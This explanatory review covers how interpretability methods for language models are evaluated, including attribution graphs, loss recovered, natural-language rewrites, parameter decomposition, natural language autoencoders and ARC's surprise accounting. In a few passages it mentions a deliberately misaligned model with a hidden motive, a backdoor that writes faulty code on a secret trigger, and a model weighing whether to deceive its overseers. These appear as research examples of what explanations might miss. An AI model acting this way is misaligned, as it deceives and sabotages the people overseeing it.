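For a model of fixed size, more zeros made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off. These results show that researchers can completely describe the interactions in a circuit, at least for simple, hand-picked tasks. The models are much smaller than leading ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

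Most models don't have such sparse weights, so researchers have to find simpler structure in a dense network, either by decomposing the weights or by tracing how features affect one another.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues do the latter for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

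ŷ(L) = W(1→L)·a(1) + W(2→L)·a(2) + … + W(L→L)·a(L)

Here ŷ(L) is the reconstructed MLP output in layer L, a(k) holds the strengths of the features in layer k, and each W is a matrix of trained weights. Replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction gives the replacement model. With 10 million features for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The original model got all of these prompts right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

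This match is too loose for tracing a single answer, so the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back as constants and keep the attention patterns from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the account is right.

An attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength times a weight fixed for that prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can see what an error contributes to later steps but not what produced it.

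Two scores summarise how much of a graph avoids these errors. The team takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

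For example, suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error, and that feature gets 70 percent of its input from tokens and 30 percent from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score is the average of the two non-error shares, with weight 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8 ≈ 0.76.

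For one real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which should be completed with "telephone", the graph built from cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. The cross-layer design therefore mainly helps with tracing complete paths.

A full graph may have millions of edges, too many for people to read, so the team prunes it and counts the removed nodes as errors. In a graph for completing an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

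Neither score depends on whether the features' labels are right, so neither measures the share of the computation that anyone understands. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. In the earlier example with parts of 3, −3 and 2, the cancelling pair would be credited with three quarters of the influence on the output, although removing both parts would leave the output unchanged.

### What the graphs explain and where they fail

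Arithmetic shows how features can work together in ways their individual labels don't describe. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Some features in the second group respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they help activate features for sums that end in 5. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

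When the researchers looked only at ordinary example texts, they mistook a feature that represents "6 plus 9" for one that represents a sum ending in 5. The two descriptions sound alike, but they belong to different steps of the calculation. The researchers noticed such mistakes because they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most subjects can't be checked this completely.

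Features may also be too narrow to be the steps of an explanation. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Researchers therefore group related features by hand. The graph scores don't test whether these groups make sense, and another researcher might group the features differently.

The graphs often fail to give a useful account. Knowledge Atlas, a collection of online reading notes, reports that they gave satisfying insight for about 25 percent of prompts. That figure depends on the researchers' own judgement and choice of prompts, so it doesn't estimate how much of the model they can explain. In one failure, almost all the nodes in the graph for a scrambled request to write malware were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

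Attention causes another kind of failure. In one example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the right place, but not how it selected that place. That choice is in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and collaborators (2026) made some progress by fine-tuning a language model so that each attention head attends to fewer tokens. This left fewer parts between one feature and the next and made the graphs easier to analyse.

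Even a graph with few errors may describe a different mechanism from the one in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up its answer step by step.

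To check for such differences, the team changed features and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because the experiment also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the direct effects follow from the same weights as the graph. Effects several steps later are a better test of the graph's predictions.

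When the team made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and much worse at matching their size. The team suspects that the local model's missing normalisation causes much of the error in size. These dictionaries had better interpretability scores for their features and lower reconstruction errors, so progress on those measures didn't bring a more faithful account of how the features interact.

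## How much performance survives when explained parts replace the originals?

The most direct way to test an account of a network is to replace one or more of the network's layers with it and measure how well the model still predicts text. Missing features, wrong explanations and overlooked interactions should all make the predictions worse, so this one measurement can reflect faults that scores for individual features miss.

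### Measuring the damage

The raw result is a rise in next-token loss, which is hard to judge by itself. Researchers therefore often compare it with the damage from having no layer at all. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

loss recovered = [L(zero) − L(substitute)] / [L(zero) − L(original)]

L(original) is the loss of the untouched model, L(substitute) is the loss with the substitute in place, and L(zero) is the loss when zeros replace the layer's output. A value of 1 means the substitute leaves the loss unchanged, 0 means it is no better than zeros, and a negative value means it is worse than zeros. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the loss recovered is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

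This value depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they raised it to 8 in another layer, a substitute with a loss of 3.1 would recover 0.98, although it would do the same harm as before.

Training compute recovered avoids this problem by using the model's own training as the scale. The researcher looks up how far the original model had got in its training when it was as good as the model with the substitute is now:

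training compute recovered = 100 × C* / C

C is all the compute that went into training, and C* is the amount after which the original model's loss equalled L(substitute).

A small rise in loss can undo the gains from a large share of the training compute, because the loss falls fast at the start of training and slowly at the end. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by 0.3, a substitute that raises the loss by 0.03 leaves the model performing as if it had been trained with 79 percent of the compute. A rise of 0.1 is equivalent to training with 46 percent of the compute, and a rise of 0.3 to training with 10 percent.

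Real models behave similarly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71. One substitute for it has a loss of 3.02, so the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) falls from 6.7 to 4.9 percent. The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8.0 percent of its training. But random guessing among the 50,277 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8. If that is the floor instead of zeros, the substitute recovers 96 percent of the performance.

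Both figures are correct, but they differ because most of a model's advantage over guessing comes from simple things it learns early, such as which words are common and how sentences fit together. A substitute can get nearly all of that right and still lose most of what the model learned later. Training compute recovered is therefore the better measure of whether an explanation covers the abilities that take more training to learn.

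But comparing this measure across models is risky. If developers keep training a model long after its loss has almost stopped falling, even a tiny rise in loss corresponds to a much earlier point in training. Two models with the same loss can also fail on different texts, so a model that recovers 10 percent may not closely resemble the original at that stage of its training.

In 2024, Gao and collaborators at OpenAI replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE that had 16 million features. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the resulting model performed about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is still a useful reference point because researchers rarely report this measure.

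### Running a layer from written explanations

Gao and collaborators' test used the features' real strengths, so its result didn't depend on whether anyone could explain them. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to run part of a network from the explanations instead.

A transcoder was trained to replace the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at each token. It also had a skip connection, a matrix that maps the input to the output without using any features.

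With its features at their real strengths, the transcoder alone reduced the model's performance to that of an early version of Pythia-160M that had seen only 25 percent of the training data. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer did worse, matching a version that had seen around 10 percent. These estimates are rough because the loss of successive versions of Pythia-160M doesn't fall steadily on the test texts.

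Paulo and Belrose then replaced the part of the transcoder that computes the features' strengths:

1. A language model writes a one-sentence explanation of each feature, based on texts that activate it.
2. Another model, Llama 3 8B, reads one explanation and one text, and rates from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each.
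3. They rescale each feature's ratings so that the feature is active about as often, and about as strongly, as it really is.
4. They keep the 32 highest values and set all the others to zero.
5. The transcoder turns these values into an output for the layer, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

Every token needs 32,768 separate ratings, so testing 10,000 texts took about 327 million of them.

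With all features simulated in this way, the model performed as well as the original had after 10 to 15 percent of its training. Setting the output of the sparse MLP to zero gave nearly the same result, so the loss recovered was close to zero. A simulator that ignored the explanations and called every feature inactive would have done almost as well. The SAE gave similar results.

False alarms were the main problem. Suppose the simulator's specificity, the share of inactive features it correctly calls inactive, is 99 percent. At each token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are inactive, so about 327 inactive features would look active. If the simulator also found all 32 active features, and kept 32 of the features that looked active without being able to tell which were real, only about three of those it kept would be right. Specificity would have to be about 99.9 percent for false alarms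 to be as rare as real activations.

The actual specificity was around 80 percent before rescaling, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had hardly been trained. Rescaling removed most of the false alarms, but it also set many correctly detected features to zero.

An explanation that correctly identifies 80 percent of active cases and 99 percent of inactive ones would get a high detection score, about 0.9. But the score treats each explanation separately, so it doesn't reflect how errors accumulate when all the features have to work at once.

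Detection scores can still show which explanations are better, even though a high score doesn't mean that an explanation is good enough to replace the feature. Explanations with higher detection scores had higher specificity and higher sensitivity (the share of active cases that the simulator finds). When Paulo and Belrose simulated only some of the features and left the rest at their real strengths, choosing the features with the best scores did less damage than choosing at random.

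The result may understate how well explanations can work in general. Llama 3 8B is a weak model by current standards, and each explanation was a single sentence. The rescaling was also imprecise, because the average feature is active on only about ten of the 10,000 texts used for fitting. When Paulo and Belrose fitted the rescaling directly to the real distribution of activations, the rewritten model outperformed the zero baseline. They expected a similar improvement from using ten times as many texts, but didn't have the resources to test this.

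On the other hand, the test was generous in some ways. It replaced one of twelve layers, kept the skip connection without explaining it, and used real activations to correct how often each feature fires. Rewriting every MLP this way would probably have made the model unusable.

### Dividing up the weights

Goodfire, an interpretability company, took on a whole model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides the network's weights into small pieces instead of finding features in its activations. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum:

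W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

A piece uvᵀ outputs a vector along u in proportion to the incoming activation's component along v. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training is meant to keep Δ small.

A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has an importance of 0.2, scaling it to any strength between 0.2 and 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. Training penalizes the use of many pieces at once, which pushes the second network to rate as many of them as possible unimportant.

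The method also has to get the same output whichever unimportant pieces it weakens. This is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. For example, VPD has to count two pieces that cancel each other out as important, because removing just one would change the output. No one can test every combination, so the training uses some random combinations and some adversarial ones, found by searching for those that do the most damage.

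The team applied this to the 67-million-parameter model, which has four layers. It divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 were ever important. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token. The performance depends greatly on which pieces remain, even with the remainder Δ left out in every case:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
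|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4 percent result shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but not that the model has become simpler, because all the pieces are switched on at every token. Someone trying to follow one prediction would have to rely on the two hundred or so pieces that the method marks as important, and those recover only 11.8 percent.

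This is about the same as the figure for the GPT-4 SAE, but VPD replaced the attention and MLP weights in every layer, while the SAE replaced the activations in only one layer. VPD therefore seems to do better, although the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is rough.

The decomposition fails under a longer adversarial search. The team measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. After 20 steps of search for the most harmful combination, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67.

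Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces nearly destroy the model when weakened together. Goodfire's team argues that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway, because a long search can perhaps add up thousands of tiny effects that never coincide in normal use. Still, the pieces are unimportant in most combinations but not all, and it is unclear how much failure a faithful decomposition should allow.

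### When feature scores and performance disagree

In the same study, the team ran the intruder test, in which a language model picks the odd one out of several texts, on VPD's pieces and on transcoder features. When a piece counted as active only if its importance was above 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. But when each method replaced all four MLPs, VPD preserved more performance for the same number of active parts. Two decompositions can therefore have similar scores for their individual parts and still differ in how well they replace the network.

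The cut-off of 0.1 also affected the intruder scores, which were much lower when any importance above 0 counted as active. Yet the pieces recover almost the same amount of training compute with either cut-off, 11.8 and 11.3 percent. The higher cut-off made the pieces look much more coherent without explaining more of what the model does.

Improving one measure can even make the other worse. When the team trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output instead of each layer's output, VPD lost its performance advantage, but these transcoders' features were less coherent than VPD's pieces. A researcher who chose between transcoders by intruder score alone might pick the ones that are worse at replacing the model.

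All these comparisons come from one small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. They also don't test any explanations. VPD computes its loss from the pieces themselves, so the loss would be the same if every label were wrong. The recovered performance measures how much of the model the selected pieces account for, but a person would still have to work out what those pieces do.

### Rebuilding activations from text

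In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that does make the written explanation carry the information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

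The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This reward alone wouldn't produce readable text, so both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. After this stage, the rebuilt activations explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance of the originals, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

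This test is quite different from Paulo and Belrose's, although its result looks much better. Variance explained can be high even when the lost part matters a great deal to the network, so it doesn't show how much next-token performance would survive. The verbalizer also writes a new description for every activation, whereas an explanation of a feature has to be right on every text.

The descriptions do contain information about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, a description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a mouse rhyme. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*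 (2026) also describes a separate test in which an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with this tool and in less than 3 percent without it.

But the descriptions also contain many false statements. In the couplet example, a description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. For a text on Korean historical records, a description names a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details like these, and so are statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

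In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted such errors in descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text the open model had read up to that point. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims.

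This overstates the number of false claims, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next would also count as unsupported. Even so, many errors are plain. For example, one text says the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three different names, all wrong.

Better reconstruction doesn't keep false claims out of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. But the descriptions also became more informative, in that another language model could use them to answer more specific questions about the text.

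### How false text can rebuild an activation

A false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction because the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer. The reconstructor doesn't need the right name for the Jonn Hart text. An unusual name in the right kind of sentence may be enough to indicate that the model is partway through spelling out someone's real name, and that may account for most of the activation.

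Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A library's shelf mark similarly picks out one book among millions without telling you what is in it. They also think that editing experiments like the one with the rhyme can show that an activation affects the output, but not whether the activation is a belief, a plan or a record of the instructions.

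In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the difference between picking out an activation and describing it correctly, using the reconstructor of one released autoencoder as a judge. In all 320 comparisons, the judge matched an activation with its own description rather than one from a different conversation. Denamganaï then replaced single claims in the descriptions with false ones. The judge ranked the unedited version higher only 60.2 percent of the time over 35 cases, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the judge's accuracy on this test may be no better than chance.

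The unedited descriptions probably contained false claims already, so this tests whether the judge notices one more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy for checking individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions does little harm in both studies, so the pair of models doesn't seem to use a secret code.

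True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show this for activations of length 1. The smallest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The statement "it is horizontal" is true and rules out half of them. But left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the statement. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that would recognise this kind of information, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims in their tests.

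In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reward the verbalizer directly for true claims during a short last phase of training. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little harm to most other abilities. They also found that long training can make the descriptions less useful in some ways. For example, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem while reconstruction was still improving.

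When scores are used to measure understanding, it matters which model reads the explanations. In Paulo and Belrose's test, Llama had no special training with the explainer, so it had to interpret the explanations more or less as a person would. In a natural language autoencoder, the reader is trained with the explainer and can learn to get the right activation from a sentence that would mislead a person. A high score from the autoencoder is therefore much weaker evidence of human understanding, unless someone has checked the sentences separately.

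### Can a nearly perfect substitute miss what matters?

Even a substitute made only of true explanations could leave out something dangerous. Suppose a model writes faulty code whenever a secret phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one text in a million. A substitute that captured everything else would predict those texts badly. But even if its loss on each of them were 10 higher than the original model's, its average loss would be only 0.00001 higher. If the test texts didn't include the phrase, the measure would show a full recovery.

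The same problem affects abilities that are not secret. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion between researchers, one participant points out that if performance is measured from a model with its parts ablated, the small, old model GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover most of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. The participant also gives a rough estimate that starts instead from a simple model that predicts from the frequencies of single words or word pairs. By that estimate, an account of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 percent of the performance would only reach the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On this view, an account needs to recover about 99 percent before it explains much about the abilities that raise safety concerns.

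Another participant doubts that anyone could reach 99 percent. Language models may consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways. Any substitute also pushes the rest of the network slightly outside its normal range, so replacing a part would lose some performance even if the explanation were right. The sceptic replies that the explanation could just as well be wrong in an important way. Retraining the rest of the network around the substitute might help settle this, but could also let the network compensate for a bad explanation.

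Existing explanations fall far short of 99 percent, even for single parts. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. A loose explanation of this head recovered 77 percent of its effect on the loss across ordinary text, and a more specific explanation recovered 30 to 40 percent.

Loss recovered can still track intellectual progress. Ordinary text involves grammar, facts, style and reasoning, and nobody has a ready-made program that predicts it well. To rebuild most of a language model's performance from explanations that people understand, researchers would have to learn a great deal about how to do what the model does. Raising loss recovered from 10 to 90 percent would be a major achievement, even if the explanations still missed a backdoor.

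The argument is weaker for tasks such as addition, where people already know a method that works. A researcher could replace the network's adder with an ordinary one and recover all the performance without learning how the network adds. For such tasks, an explanation also has to pass a test like causal scrubbing, which checks whether its steps match the network's.

Some hidden behaviour would also be hard to leave out of a nearly complete account. If a large share of inputs led a model to consider whether to deceive its overseers, an account that recovered 99.9 percent of the model's performance on those inputs would probably have to include this reasoning. A planted backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears could still go unnoticed.

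The discussion also includes a proposed test that gives more weight to advanced abilities. Researchers would choose tasks on which a large model is far better than a small one, work out how the large model does them, and build that explanation into the small model. If the small model then closed 80 percent of the performance gap, the explanation would have to contain much of what the large model had learned beyond the basics.

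## Can a measure also count the cost of the explanation?

An exact copy of a network would pass any substitution test perfectly without explaining anything. To measure understanding, researchers therefore have to weigh how much an explanation accounts for against how long or complicated it is. Several proposals do this for the network as a whole, not for one feature at a time.

### Proofs scored by their length

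Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. They judge the proof by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real accuracy, and by how much arithmetic it takes to compute the guarantee from the weights, which is a proxy for the proof's length.

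Two kinds of proof about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no work. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but takes an enormous amount of work. A copy of the network doesn't reduce that work, because someone would still have to run the copy on every input.

The team trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could check them all.

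They first worked out by ordinary interpretability methods how the networks do the task. The attention head copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The number 50 therefore gets almost 500 times as much attention as 45. The more of this account the team used, the shorter the proofs became:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
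|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

A simplified input contains at most three different numbers. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the second proof checks inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25), which have the same largest number and the same last number. If the network is right on all the simplified versions, a general argument about attention guarantees that it is right on the original. Checking only simplified inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof groups all the numbers well below the largest one and assumes the worst case for them.

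Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. The count is about a billion for the first proof, one for each possible answer to each input. It is about 16,000 for the second proof and about 8,000 for the third.

The guarantee also depends on whether the explanation is right. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted this assumption better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced them.

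### Why short proofs guarantee little

A proof has to allow for every combination of errors that nobody has ruled out, however unlikely. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that handles the parts separately has to assume the first adds 0 while the second subtracts 10. The team found ways to handle some related quantities together. Without one of these methods, the guarantee of the third proof drops from 70 to 35 percent for about the same amount of work.

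Small errors also add up. A thousand errors of size 1 with random signs usually sum to about 32, but in the worst case they sum to 1,000. Something similar happened in these networks, where the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The team could simplify the product with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

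Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs will work less well on deeper networks, where errors can pass through many more steps. The team also learned nothing substantially new about these networks from the proofs.

### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded this work, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes arguments that treat things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess unless someone finds a pattern. Unlike a proof, the guess may be wrong. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC reports that an argument of this kind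 gave estimates much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

To score these arguments, ARC uses a method called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation. Both terms are in bits, so they can be added, unlike the length of a proof and its guarantee.

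ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs "true" if both its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

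| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noting the final OR takes 1 bit of explanation and reduces the total surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

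The next step compares the two halves at 15 pairs of matching positions, checking whether both have a NOT gate or only one does. The answers follow a regular pattern, so the two halves disagree more often than chance would predict, and the probability of "true" rises to 0.78125. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the other way round. Specifying these seven pairs takes 7 bits. The bottom half is now the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and no surprise remains.

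The total is a poor guide to partial progress. The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the final 23 bits, but noticing it lowers the total by only 0.08. A researcher who tracked only the total might dismiss this discovery, although the complete explanation depends on it.

### When is a network fully understood?

The designer of the circuit chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its opposite. About one in 2²³ random circuits of the same shape would show the whole pattern, so the design involved about 23 bits of selection. The explanation accounts for all 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

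ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026, applies the same idea to training. On this view, someone fully understands a network when they can estimate its performance from its structure with total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

An explanation that just lists every weight would usually fail this test, because much of the detail in the weights is left over from their random starting values. But ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation if the network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

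The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers one by one and have to give the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its preference for the second position is

a·x₁ − b·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers. The values of a and b are always positive, but they depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. If a and b were equal everywhere, the network would never make a mistake. ARC counts the surprise of its explanation as follows:

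- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in four of the regions, where this is enough to ensure the right answer
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a and b in the other two regions, where they agree to within one part in 2¹¹

The total is about 40 bits. The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remains.

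ARC calls it plausible that training also put in about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make a and b nearly equal, but ARC hasn't measured this. The only firm limit is the total size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The claim of full understanding therefore rests partly on a judgement about training.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many steps, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one. Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

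### Known features in an unexplained network

The third network that ARC describes has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers looked for meaningful features in it, as they would in a larger model, and found them in five of the neurons.

One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the numbers 3 and 7, these neurons are at about 3 and 4. If the next number is 2, they change to 7 and 0. The other three neurons compare the latest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave out one earlier number.

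These descriptions are far better than the usual one-sentence label. They are derived from the weights and give each neuron's approximate value on any input, as well as the connections among the five neurons. Yet ARC couldn't use them to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, which makes them harder to describe. Errors from the approximations also matter more for the more complex neurons.

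The researchers extended the same idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time. This proves that features of this kind are enough to do the task well. It doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3 percent of the time, and most of that network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one.

The average score could easily be high despite this gap. Even if all 16 neurons had excellent explanations, someone would still have to work out how the remaining errors combine. The network gets about one list in 21 wrong, and a description of how it succeeds can't explain that error rate.

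This is only one small network, and the features of a large model may be easier to separate. But language models can easily do this task too, so ARC argues that completely understanding a language model practically requires being able to explain networks like this one first.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure, with the same precision they would get by running it on random inputs using the same compute. People have since found more structure in the network, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have met the challenge. In May 2026, ARC still called such estimates for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". One of its researchers also wrote in a 2026 overview that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires both finding the structure in a network and using it in an estimate.

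### Competing with sampling

Bits of surprise are hard to count in a complicated network, so ARC increasingly uses a more practical measure. The usual way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is p and there are N inputs, the average squared error of this estimate is

p(1 − p) / N

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3 percent from 10,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and four times as many inputs would halve it. To compete, an estimate deduced from the network's structure (a mechanistic estimate) must have an error at least as small for the same compute. An explanation that takes too much compute to use fails this test even if it is correct.

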